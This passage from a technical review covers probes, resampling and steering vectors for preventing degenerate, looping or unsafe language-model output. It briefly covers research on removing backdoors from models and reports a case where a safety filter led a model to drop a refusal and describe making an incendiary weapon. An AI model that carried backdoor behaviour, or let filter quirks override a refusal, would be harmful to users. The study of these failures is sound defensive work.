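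The candidates also have to differ, so selection depends on random sampling. A model that always picks the most likely token would write the same passage on every attempt. If each attempt passes with probability s, a system that stops at the first pass or after N attempts makes (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ) / s attempts on average. With N = 8, that is 1.25 attempts when 80% of passages pass and 3.1 when 30% do.

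Scoring the continuations adds little computation. *HSRM* (2026) chooses among finished solutions using activations the model already computed while writing them, so the scorer needs no further pass through the model. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a scorer made only of linear layers, which outperformed reward models (separate models trained to grade text) with less than 0.005% of their parameters.

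### Rescuing a story that has gone wrong

In the Typhoon project, Wei and colleagues tested whether selection could bring a story back after it had degenerated. They cut windows of ten consecutive passages from earlier runs, left the text exactly as the model had written it, and counted how many of the ten the LLM judge had flagged. They collected 200 windows for each count from zero to ten. Llama then wrote the next passage for every window in four ways:

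- with no intervention;
- with redrawing, in which the system generated again while the probe's estimated probability of degeneration exceeded 0.5, up to eight attempts, and otherwise kept the least degenerate attempt;
- with steered redrawing, which was the same except that the retries added a vector pointing from degenerate passages towards Conrad's prose;
- with that vector added every time and no probe.

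The judge, not the probe, decided whether each new passage was clean. With no intervention, 82% of new passages were clean after ten clean passages, and 28% were clean after ten degenerate ones. The table shows how much each method raised the share of clean passages on the 1,800 windows with at least two flagged passages.

| Method | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw when flagged | 14.6 | 12.0 to 17.3 |
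| Redraw with steering when flagged | 13.7 | 10.9 to 16.4 |
| Always steer, no probe | 1.8 | −0.9 to 4.4 |

Nearly all the benefit came from discarding bad passages. Adding the vector to the retries didn't help, and steering every passage had no clear effect. The vector was weak because Wei and colleagues had found that stronger steering damaged the text. The same judge had also supplied the first round of labels for the probe's training data, so anything the judge tends to miss could affect both the probe and the measured gain.

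The gain depended heavily on the kind of failure. Wei and colleagues built separate sets of windows in which at least two thirds of the flagged passages had failed in the same way. Redrawing gained 19.0 points after assistant behaviour, 11.6 after drift and only 5.3 after incoherence. This is likely because a model that has just apologised to the reader can still go back to writing about the ship on the next draw, whereas a context full of repeated words makes more repetition likely on every draw.

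*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) provides similar evidence from reasoning models. It compares adding a difference-of-means vector with control based on a probe's predictions of later behaviour. On a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods had about equally strong effects when the vector was weak enough to keep the loss of quality under 10%. The vector raised perplexity in 9 of 12 scenarios. But on QwQ-32B, the vector usually had the stronger effect.

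### Why eight draws gain so little

A simple calculation suggests that redrawing should have done far better. Suppose every draw after ten degenerate passages had an independent 28% chance of being clean, and the probe never made a mistake. The chance of at least one clean passage in eight draws would be

1 − 0.72⁸ = 0.93

That would be a gain of 65 points. The measured gain of 14.6 points also averages in less contaminated windows, where more passages were clean to begin with, but that explains little of the difference. Even if half of all draws were clean, a perfect probe choosing among eight draws would find a clean one 99.6% of the time, a gain of nearly 50 points.

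The calculation wrongly treats all contexts as equally difficult, when the 28% is an average. Suppose a quarter of the contexts always led to a clean passage, and the rest did so only 4% of the time. The average would still be 28%, but choosing perfectly among eight draws would raise it only to 46%, because the extra draws would help only in the hard contexts, which would need far more than eight.

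Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured this effect on mathematics problems. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a problem on 27% of its attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have produced at least one correct answer for 96% of the problems. The measured success rates implied only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

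The effect also changes how quickly extra draws reduce the chance of failure. For one context with success probability p, the chance of failing all N draws is (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across contexts, the average chance is 1 / (N + 1), which shrinks much more slowly. After eight draws it is 11%, compared with 0.4% if p were 0.5 everywhere. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves a general version of this result. When many problems are very hard, average performance improves as a power law, much more slowly than the exponential improvement on each problem.

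Bad candidates also seemed to cluster in the Typhoon runs. In a later experiment with eight candidates per step, the probe rejected 3.0 to 3.4 of them on average. If the rejections had been independent, it would have rejected all eight in roughly 0.04% to 0.11% of steps, but it did so in 0.2% to 1.1%.

The calculation also assumes a perfect probe. Let p be the probability that a draw is clean, t the probability that the probe accepts a clean passage, and f the probability that it accepts a degenerate one. A draw is then both clean and accepted with probability a = t·p, and accepted at all with probability s = t·p + f·(1 − p). Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a clean, accepted passage after at most N draws is

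(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the share of accepted passages that are clean, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the probe accepts at least one passage, which approaches 1 as N grows. With p = 0.28, t = 0.8 and f = 0.25, the chance of getting a clean passage is 54.6% with eight draws and 55.4% with a thousand.

In difficult contexts, more of the passages the probe accepts are also bad. With the same t and f, 83% of accepted passages are clean when 60% of draws are clean, but only 14% are when 5% of draws are clean. A passage accepted on the eighth attempt therefore deserves less trust than one accepted on the first. In the Typhoon recovery test, about one in five of the passages the probe accepted was degenerate, and that share would have remained even if every window had produced a passing draw.

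In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) calculated how such errors affect the best number of attempts. They had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then used a much larger set to find programs that had passed despite a bug. A correct program earned 1 point, a faulty one lost up to 8, and giving up earned nothing. The best limit was often below ten attempts, even with free computing time, and sometimes zero when the penalty for a faulty program was high enough. A chatbot could stop and report that it has no good answer, but an art installation can't give up because it always needs a next passage.

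A second probe would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight LLM judges.

A selector may not need activations at all, so the probe should also be compared with one that uses only the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe chose one of four answers to each question. On 39 questions whose answers included both right and wrong ones, it picked a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line, picked a right answer 35 times. On a second set of 32 questions, the probe was right 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, too small a difference to settle whether activations help. For Typhoon, a filter for repeated and misspelled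 words would be a natural comparison for the probe on incoherent passages, though it would miss most drift.

### Adaptive steering

The candidates can also come from a steered model. The Typhoon installation is meant to follow the weather in Conrad's book, so the artist rated each of the book's 529 paragraphs on the Beaufort wind scale, from 0 for calm to 12 for a hurricane. Wei and colleagues steer the model with the difference between its average activations on calm and on stormy paragraphs. Steering by a fixed amount gives only rough control, because how stormy it makes the text varies with context.

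Their solution, adaptive steering, combines the push with selection. They first tested 224 combinations of layer and strength and chose eight that produced fairly coherent text at evenly spaced levels of storminess. At every step, the model writes eight candidates, one with each combination. A second probe estimates how stormy each candidate is, and the system keeps the one closest to the target rating. This selection corrects for the unpredictable effect of the push.

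To measure how well each method followed the book, Wei and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the storm probe's scores and the target ratings. It was 0.96 for adaptive steering, 0.80 for a single steered candidate and 0.36 for instructions in the prompt. The 0.96 is partly circular, since the same probe chose the passages and scored them. But when the artist rated a shuffled sample without seeing the context, the ratings correlated with the targets at 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting.

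Adaptive steering did not prevent damage to the text. The judge flagged 58% of passages under adaptive steering, compared with 65% for a single steered candidate and 50% for no steering. A system that selects among steered candidates will still produce text damaged by steering unless its selection method also checks for that damage.

The method is fast enough to run live. For each minute of finished audio, an RTX A5000 workstation graphics card took about 8.7 seconds to generate all eight candidates in parallel and 0.24 seconds to score them. Turning the chosen text into speech took 20 seconds. These figures are for a context of ten passages, and longer contexts take longer.

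### Rejection over thousands of passages

The recovery experiment tested one passage at a time. In a long run, every accepted passage becomes part of the context for later ones, so rejecting a degenerate passage also keeps it from influencing the text that follows. To measure this effect, Wei and colleagues added the degeneracy probe to adaptive steering. The system first discarded candidates with a degeneracy score above 0.5, then chose the remaining candidate closest to the target weather. If all eight scored above 0.5, it kept the least degenerate one. Both probes used the same stored activations, so the extra test added almost no computation.

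The longest runs had 8,464 passages each, with the last 100 as context. In these, the judge flagged 19% to 50% of passages in runs with rejection and 79% to 92% in runs without it, which included both unsteered generation and ordinary adaptive steering. Wei and colleagues also found that in runs of 529 and 2,116 passages, every run with rejection had a smaller share of flagged passages than any run without it.

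These reductions are much larger than the 14.6 points in the recovery test, probably because that test began with contexts that were already contaminated, while the long runs began with Conrad's opening paragraph and could stay clean for longer. The best runs came close to the one-in-five limit set by the probe's errors, but the worst were well above it, perhaps because accepted mistakes accumulated in the context and made later candidates worse.

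Wei and colleagues also tried steering away from degeneration whenever the probe flagged all eight candidates. This didn't change the results, but it happened on at most about 1% of steps, so the steering vector had little chance to have an effect.

Rejection made the story's weather follow the target ratings less closely. In the 529-passage runs, the correlation between the two fell from 0.96 to 0.79, about the same as with a single steered candidate. Almost all of the loss was in calm scenes. At Beaufort force 2 and below, the average error rose from 0.03–0.15 to 0.19–0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1. From force 4 upwards, the two methods differed by no more than 0.08.

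This happens because the storm probe scores drifted prose as calm. A drawing-room scene has no wind, so adaptive steering had been meeting its calm targets with such scenes. Once the degeneracy probe removed them, few calm candidates were left. The original 0.96 was therefore partly inflated, because it counted passages that had drifted away from the ship as successful calm weather at sea. The rest of the drop is a real loss, which generating more calm candidates might reduce.

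### Cutting a loop short

Rejecting a whole answer wastes useful text when a reasoning model has written thousands of good tokens before it starts to repeat itself. *Word Salad Chopper* (Xie, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) removes only the repetitive part. It splits a model's reasoning into chunks at blank lines and counts a chunk as "word salad" if it is nearly identical in meaning to an earlier one. When three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by always choosing the most likely token, 57% to 63% of the tokens they wrote were word salad.

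Comparing every chunk with all earlier ones is too slow to do during generation, so Xie and colleagues trained a linear probe to do the job. It reads the last layer's activation at the blank line that ends each chunk. For training, they took the model's reasoning on 1,000 questions, found where sustained repetition began, and labelled every later chunk as bad. During generation, the method works in three stages:

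1. **Detect.** Wait until the probe flags two long chunks in a row, or five chunks of fewer than about ten tokens.
2. **Chop.** Stop and cut the text back at that point.
3. **Regenerate.** Add the sentence "I can find a clearer solution if I focus on the core problem." Then let the model continue for a limited number of tokens, usually 4,000.

The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token, and at 0.6 it samples.

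| Test | Temperature | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 90.0% | 90.5% | −25% |
| MATH-500 | 0 | 87.6% | 86.8% | −31% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0 | 45.0% | 42.4% | −54% |
| GSM8K | 0.6 | 89.8% | 90.0% | −3% |
| MATH-500 | 0.6 | 90.8% | 90.4% | −11% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.6 | 37.9% | 36.3% | −20% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.6 | 43.4% | 43.4% | −14% |

The savings are largest where looping is worst. The biggest drop in accuracy was five of 198 questions, on GPQA-Diamond at temperature 0. Regeneration is essential because chopping alone lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by more than 11 points. Regeneration recovered nearly all of that loss.

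A general penalty on repeated words is much less selective than the probe. At temperature 0.6, a standard frequency penalty, which makes a token less likely each time the model uses it, cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.8% to 43.8%. Mathematics requires repeating the same symbols, and the penalty applies to this useful repetition too. The probe method intervenes only after the probe has flagged several chunks. Running the probe takes about 5 milliseconds per chunk, which Xie and colleagues estimate would slow generation by 0.4% if the model waited for each result.

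The probe detects loops but does not predict them. In one example, the repeated text was a doubt about why the model's step-by-step sum came to 9,997. The probe's score was almost zero when this doubt first appeared, at chunk 209, and still only 0.00004 when it returned at chunk 255. By chunk 430 the score was 1. Some repetition may therefore remain in the context after the cut, and Xie and colleagues report that some regenerated answers fell into loops again. Their method doesn't test the new text, but the token limit keeps a second loop short. The probe was also less accurate on a newer model, Qwen3-8B, averaging about 83%, compared with 90% to 94% on the Qwen version at temperature 0.

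### Filtering one token at a time

Selection can also work on single tokens. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a probe to estimate the probability that the finished response will be safe, given the prompt and the response so far. They call this probability the value, V. The probe is a small three-layer neural network trained on 16 to 24 sampled responses to each of 5,000 prompts, with labels from an LLM judge.

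At each step, the model proposes a token and the probe estimates the value of the response with that token added. If the estimate is at least a threshold c, the system keeps the token. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. With c = 0.5, the system rejects the first token and chooses the other two with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, in the same proportion as before. Rival methods raise or lower the probability of every token according to its value, so they also alter responses that were never at risk of becoming degenerate or unsafe.

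With a perfect probe, the threshold also limits how many safe responses the filter disturbs. Take 1,000 responses to a prompt for which 90% are safe, and let c = 0.3. Of the responses whose value ever falls below 0.3, more than 70% will turn out unsafe, by the definition of value. There are only 100 unsafe responses, so at most about 143 responses can fall below the threshold, and at most 43 of those are safe. The filter therefore disturbs no more than 4.8% of the 900 safe responses. In general, if p is the share of safe responses, the limit is

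c·(1 − p) / ((1 − c)·p)

A trained probe's errors can break this limit, so Einbinder and colleagues set c by experiment. They record the probe's lowest value in each of several hundred safe responses, then choose c so that only a share α of these responses would have triggered the filter. Like the false-alarm budget in De Negri's early-warning tests, α applies to whole responses. It holds for new prompts only if they resemble the ones used to set c.

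The table shows results on HH-RLHF, a collection of prompts that includes many harmful requests. Without the filter, 84% of responses were harmless.

| α | Harmless | Helpful | Responses left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83% | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44% | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 57.4 |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 13% | 44.7 |

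The filter produced no measurable gain in safety when unnecessary changes were strictly limited. Removing more than half of the harmful responses required allowing changes to as many as 45% of the safe ones. The measured loss of helpfulness overstates the real loss, because the judge counted compliance with a harmful request as helpful and so gave proper refusals lower scores. The measured loss is also within the margin of error for most rows. At the strictest setting, the filter ran out of acceptable tokens at least once in 68% of responses and had to use the fallback.

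The filter can make an individual response worse. In one example, the unmodified model declined a request about an incendiary weapon and suggested reading about its history. With the filter, the model started the same way but chose a different word partway through and went on to describe how the weapon is made. A token passes the filter when the probe estimates that a safe ending is likely, which doesn't guarantee one, and the estimate itself can be wrong.

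Einbinder and colleagues tested their method on safety, not on broken text, and loops would be hard for it to handle. *Circular Reasoning* showed that once a loop is under way, the model gives the next repeated token a probability close to 1. If that probability is 0.99, all 40 draws will be the same token about two thirds of the time, and the fallback will have to accept it. A token filter would have to act before the loop began, while other tokens were still likely.

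## Why can a direction that detects a failure fail to correct it?

In the Typhoon recovery test, the probe helped reject degenerate passages, but constant steering with a vector computed from similar examples had no clear effect. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) call this kind of gap a "read/write dissociation", meaning that one direction is best for detecting a behaviour and another is best for changing it. They trace it to work from 2023 on making models answer truthfully, in which steering with the weights of a logistic probe worked less well than steering with a difference-of-means direction.

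### Why the best detector points elsewhere

Suppose that good and bad text produce two clouds of activations with the same shape but different centres. Let m be the good centre minus the bad one, and let S be the covariance, which records how much each number in the activation varies and how strongly the numbers vary together. A linear detector with weights w works well if the centres are far apart along w compared with the spread of each cloud, so the best w maximises

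(w·m)² / (wᵀSw)

The maximum is at w = S⁻¹m, or any multiple of it. If the clouds are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction), logistic regression approaches this direction as its training data grows. This direction is the same as that of m only in special cases, such as when the numbers are uncorrelated and all vary equally.

Take activations with just two numbers. The centres differ by 1 on the first number and not at all on the second, so m = (1, 0). Within each cloud, both numbers have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. Then

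S⁻¹m = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

which points along (0.74, −0.67). The second number gets almost as much weight as the first, although the clouds don't differ on it, because it indicates how much of the first number is ordinary variation. With both numbers the detector has an AUROC of 0.95. With the first alone it would have 0.76. A doctor judging whether patients are overweight compares weight with height for the same reason. Height improves the diagnosis, but the quickest way to lower the combined score would be to lose weight and grow taller at the same time.

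Steering along the detector's direction has the same flaw. The activations' standard deviation along it is only about 0.32, compared with 1 along m, so a push of length 1 moves an activation about three standard deviations. It also changes the second number by 0.67. If the bad centre is at (0, 0), a shorter push of 0.74 is enough to give it the same score as the good centre at (1, 0), so the detector can't distinguish the two. But that push ends at (0.55, −0.50), which is only 55% of the way to the good centre on the first number and differs from it by 0.50 on the second.

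The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74 in the example, but they can be much further apart in real activations, which have thousands of correlated numbers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a cosine similarity of 0.10, close to a right angle, between a probe's weights and the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. Some of that gap may be noise from fitting the probe to limited data. Logistic probes usually include a penalty on large weights, and a stronger penalty turns the probe back towards m.

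### Reading a consequence

The example assumes that the number on which the clouds differ controls what the model writes. That number could instead be a consequence of the failure, or merely accompany it. In either case, pushing along even the difference of means would work poorly, because changing the number would not remove the cause of the failure.

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested whether a model's answers depend on the direction read by a truth probe, which detects whether the model treats a statement as true. When asked to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, models from four open families called 41% to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The probe's readings shifted with the answers. But removing the probe's direction from the activations undid only 0%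 to 13% of the change, when it should have undone most of it if the answers depended on that direction. A second probe, placed where the model gives its answer, had scores that correlated with the answer at 0.82 to 0.94, yet its direction accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Most of the persona's influence must have reached the answer through something other than these directions.

### Both directions in the same model

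Bajwa and Poesio compared the two kinds of direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, awareness that a conversation has high stakes, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. They used the same contrasting texts to compute differences of means and to train logistic probes, including attention probes. They scaled each direction so that a coefficient of 1 closes the gap between the two classes, then added it at five neighbouring layers.

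Their main measure of steering is a yes-or-no question. The model reads a transcript that does not show the behaviour, with steering applied to the transcript's tokens, and then answers whether the behaviour is present. A shift of 0 means steering had no effect on the answer, and a shift of 1 means it changed the answer by as much as the natural difference between transcripts with and without the behaviour.

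For high stakes, the logistic probe detected better but steered worse, as expected. On real conversations unlike the training data, the best logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.737 for the best difference of means. At a steering coefficient of 2, though, the difference of means produced a shift of 1.34 and the plain logistic direction only 0.32. The results for deception were similar, with smaller numbers: the best logistic probe detected it slightly better (0.722 to 0.696), but the difference of means steered better. On one set of deception scenarios, the logistic direction shifted the model's answers the wrong way.

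The pattern reversed for sycophancy, where a difference of means taken from the last token detected best (0.879) and the attention probe's direction steered best (a shift of 0.77). Bajwa and Poesio suspect this is partly due to their data. The sycophantic and candid replies follow a template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging over the reply dilutes the difference, whereas an attention probe can learn to give that word most of the weight. The researchers also never steered with the last-token direction that detected best, so the reversal may be due more to how they pooled the tokens than to how they computed the direction.

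Even the successful shifts mostly changed how the model judged a transcript. When the model wrote its own replies to unfamiliar prompts, an LLM judge found little change for deception or high stakes. The largest shift, 1.34, came with an increase in judged high-stakes behaviour from 1.67 to only 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 10. On prompts like the training data, the difference of means raised the behaviour score from 4.08 to 7.54, and the other two directions raised it to about 5.3. All these tests try to induce a behaviour in text that lacks it, whereas correcting a failure means suppressing a behaviour that is already present. Bajwa and Poesio say suppression needs its own evaluation.

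A system that steers at the layer where its probe detects best may also be intervening too late. In their experiments, high stakes and sycophancy were easiest to detect at layers 20 and 19 of 32, but steering had the largest effect at layers 6 to 10. They chose both sets of layers using the difference of means, which slightly favours that method in the comparison.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) compared the two directions in diffusion language models, which write a text by revising all its positions over many steps. They steered sentiment, topic and style. The table shows the text's perplexity and separate classifiers' average confidence that it has the wanted attribute, both at the best steering strength found for each method.

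| Model | Attribute: unsteered | Attribute: difference of means | Attribute: probe weights | Perplexity: unsteered | Perplexity: difference of means | Perplexity: probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2% | 69.9% | 80.2% | 46 | 309 | 463 |
| SEDD | 33.4% | 97.1% | 92.5% | 48 | 73 | 136 |
| LLaDA | 35.1% | 52.8% | 44.9% | 7.1 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| DREAM | 30.8% | 95.5% | 90.0% | 8.6 | 12.2 | 13.2 |

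Probe weights clearly steer SEDD and DREAM, but on three of the four models the difference of means gave more control at a lower perplexity. On the fourth, MDLM, the probe gave more control, but both methods badly damaged the text. For these attributes, the probe's direction works, but it tends to disturb more of the text for the same control, as expected from the two-number example.

### Reading correctness without improving it

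The gap between detecting a failure and correcting it looks wider when the target is a correct answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studies Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning predicted whether its answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Kirin, who ran the study, then tried the seven steering directions mentioned earlier: a probe's weights, those weights rescaled, the mean difference, the gradient of a probe's score, and the outputs of three small trained networks. One of these networks was trained by trial and error to increase the number of right answers. It succeeded in training, but on 12 new tasks it scored 0.479, compared with 0.458 for a random push of the same size and 0.438 for no push.

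This is weak evidence that steering can't work. Several of the tests used only six tasks, and the pushes were tiny, typically changing each number in the activation by about 0.0003. The directions also came from older probes than the one that reached 0.758. Kirin's best guess is that nothing in the model's training connects these directions to right answers, and that further training would have to create the connection. A first attempt at such training, with a small adapter, changed the success rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.6 to 5.0.

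Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, used stronger pushes. They studied six diffusion models that write computer code, and labelled each program by whether it passed its tests. Their probe is a difference of means, so the covariance argument cannot explain a failure to steer with it. The probe separated passing programs from failing ones in all six models, with peak AUROCs from about 0.68 to 0.82. On one model, DiffuCoder-7B, it even detected small edits such as replacing < with <=.

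DiffuCoder solved 43.3% of its problems without steering. Pushing towards the passing programs lowered this to 38.8%, and pushing towards the failing ones lowered it to 29.8%. Random pushes of the same size left it at 42.9% on average, so the direction does influence the program. In a second experiment with 30 problems, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 with the push towards passing and 5 with the push towards failing. In both experiments, only the push towards failing had a large effect.

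Miglani and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail verdict is too coarse to guide the repair of a program. Failing programs need different fixes, such as a new loop condition or a new algorithm, so the average difference between passing and failing programs may not correspond to any particular repair. Breaking a working program is easier because many different changes can break it. The same objection applies to a single direction for degenerate text. Drift, garble and breaks of role are all labeled degenerate, but a story that has drifted to a snowfield needs a different correction than a chatbot apology does.

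A backdoor, by contrast, is one specific behaviour that a model has been trained to produce in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in a post on detecting such models, but pushing along it worked no better than pushing in random directions. No single push removed the backdoor across a family of models without breaking them. A more specific direction, built from the trigger itself, worked better, but someone who downloads a suspect model doesn't know its trigger, and the probe was supposed to work without it.

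### Repetition in protein models

Protein language models, which write sequences of amino acids instead of words, also fall into loops. They may repeat a short pattern such as AGAGAG or a single letter many times. *Controlling Repetition in Protein Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of preventing this. Proteins are useful for this comparison because a separate program, AlphaFold, can estimate whether a sequence would fold into a stable structure, and a repetitive sequence can't easily score well on that measure of quality.

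Zhang and colleagues' own method adds a difference of means between 100 sequences with little repetition and 100 with a lot. Repetitive sequences usually fold badly, so the researchers kept the two groups' average folding scores close to avoid mixing up repetition and poor folding. The table shows results for the model ProtGPT2 with examples from one protein database. Higher is better for both scores, and a higher variety score means less repetition.

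| Method | Variety, new protein | Folding, new protein | Variety, given a beginning | Folding, given a beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.728 | 0.621 | 0.836 | 0.704 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.780 | 0.622 | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Probe steering | 0.722 | 0.607 | 0.829 | 0.702 |
| Matched difference of means | 0.845 | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.743 |

Probe steering barely changed either score and did worse than simply penalising repeated letters. It was no more effective on the other two databases. Steering with the matched difference of means improved both scores every time, which is some of the best evidence that steering can reduce repetition without lowering quality.

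The comparison doesn't show that the formula for the direction made the difference, because the choice of examples also mattered. In a separate test, matched examples gave better results than randomly selected ones. The varied examples were also natural proteins, while the repetitive ones came from a model's output. As with Conrad and Llama, the direction may therefore partly separate natural sequences from generated ones. That would explain why folding improved even though the two groups had similar folding scores. Picking up this difference is a flaw in a probe, but a protein designer may want to steer towards natural proteins.

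### Attributes that probes can steer

Several methods described earlier, including LiSeCo and FASB, steer successfully along a probe's weights, so a direction that detects a failure well can also correct it in some cases.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) gives part of an answer. Steering worked better on data sets where positive and negative activations were further apart, so it is a favourable sign when a failure is easy to detect. Steering also worked better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. Toxicity and sentiment probably meet this second condition better than correctness does, because much of the difference lies in a few kinds of words. If each failing program needs a different fix, the individual differences will point in many directions and largely cancel when averaged.

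A vector that steers a model well doesn't have to be a good detector either. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined single neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Those vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did, but the neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

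### Before the behaviour or after it

A steering vector depends on which tokens supply its activations, as well as on the formula used to compute it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the choice of tokens. They steered three chat models to mention a given subject, adopt a style, refuse a request or write nonsense, and counted a response as a success only if it showed the behaviour and remained readable. Steering succeeded 19.8% of the time with activations averaged over finished answers that showed the behaviour, and 47.6% of the time with activations from the last token of a prompt requesting it.

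Ye and colleagues conclude that a useful vector captures what the model is about to do, not what it has already done. They checked this with tasks such as giving a word's antonym, where the behaviour is over once the answer appears. Activations from just before the answer again steered far better than activations from text containing it. Vectors averaged over both prompt and answer had worked fairly well, but when the researchers removed the component that resembled the state before the behaviour, success on Gemma-2-9B fell from 52.1% to 30.5%.

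The state just before a behaviour also contains much unrelated information, such as the question and the chat format. To remove it, Ye and colleagues subtracted the activation for the same final question and opening words without the request for the behaviour. With vectors computed as simple means, this raised success rates over an ordinary contrast from 60.1% to 86.3% on Gemma, from 58.4% to 72.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 34.8% to 54.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are for the best combination of layers and strength, so a fixed setting would probably do less well.

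This may be one reason why vectors against degenerate text have been weak. The Typhoon vector came from passages that had already failed, which show what a failure looks like more than how it begins. The tokens just before a loop, which De Negri and colleagues used to train their early-warning probes, might be a better source. This is still a guess, because Ye and colleagues didn't test loops and all their tasks induce a behaviour.

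There is one encouraging result on loops themselves. Researchers had asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to improve the mathematics of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B, which often looped. Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, computed a direction from them and edited the small model's weights accordingly, and the mathematics improved significantly. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, shows that this edit amounts to activation steering. In simplified form, it is

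h′ = h + (s·h)·v

where v is the fixed direction of the push and s is a "sensing vector" that sets its strength from the current activation. Training s while leaving v unchanged improved the results further. Astra's short artificial texts were also a much better source for v than Qwen's real responses. The formula gets around the read-write gap by not asking one vector to do both jobs. A probe can supply s, and v can come from whichever examples steer best.

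### One vector, four tasks

All these comparisons are about which direction to push in, with the size of the push treated as a separate matter. That fits the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. If so, a longer vector should mean more of the same concept, and adding two vectors should combine their concepts. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both expectations.

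In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn one vector v and four sizes. At the first size, adding v steered the model towards one task, such as writing with negative sentiment. At each of the other sizes, the same vector steered it towards a different task. If the layers after the push were linear, this would be impossible. Writing f for the combined effect of those layers, linearity would give

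f(h + c·v) − f(h) = c·f(v)

so a larger c could only strengthen the same change. In the second experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steer towards one task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third.

One objection is that these vectors are artificial because Hewitt trained them to behave this way, and that a difference of means might behave better. Hewitt replies that averages in a space with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and that vectors learned by gradient descent tend to steer better while preserving quality. The experiments prove that such vectors exist but not that they are common, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* offers broader evidence that steering vectors may not be simple concept directions. Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts in a small Gemma model with a sparse autoencoder,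 a network that expresses an activation as a sum of a few learned features. The features for the intended concept appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases.

Steering with an ordinary difference of means can also have effects that don't increase steadily with the coefficient. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy tests, a coefficient of 0.5 had almost no effect on judged sycophancy. At 1, the rating on unfamiliar prompts rose from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10, while the model became less likely to call a steered transcript sycophantic. At 2, the rating was low again, perhaps only because the text had become completely incoherent.

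Testing a direction at one strength therefore gives little evidence about its effect at another. Kirin's pushes were tiny, so its results don't rule out an effect at larger strengths, and a vector that works at one strength may do something else at twice that strength. This matters most for methods like LiSeCo and MERA, which set a new strength at every token.

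## How can steering itself cause degenerate text?

Wei and colleagues built vectors to remove degeneration from the Typhoon story, but steering strongly with them caused degeneration. Each vector pointed from the average activation on degenerate passages to the average on Conrad's own paragraphs. One vector covered all three classes of failure, and three others covered one class each. The researchers tested every vector at all 28 layers and at eight strengths, from 5% to 50% of the activation's usual length, by having Llama continue 12 degenerate passages and six clean ones. When Llama continued the degenerate passages without steering, the LLM judge rated 83% of the continuations clean. That share was 78% at the weakest strength and fell steadily to 10% at the strongest.

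The best settings only stayed at or near the unsteered level. Wei and colleagues chose from these settings for their recovery test, so they used the all-purpose vector at a strength of just 0.05.

### The probe reported success

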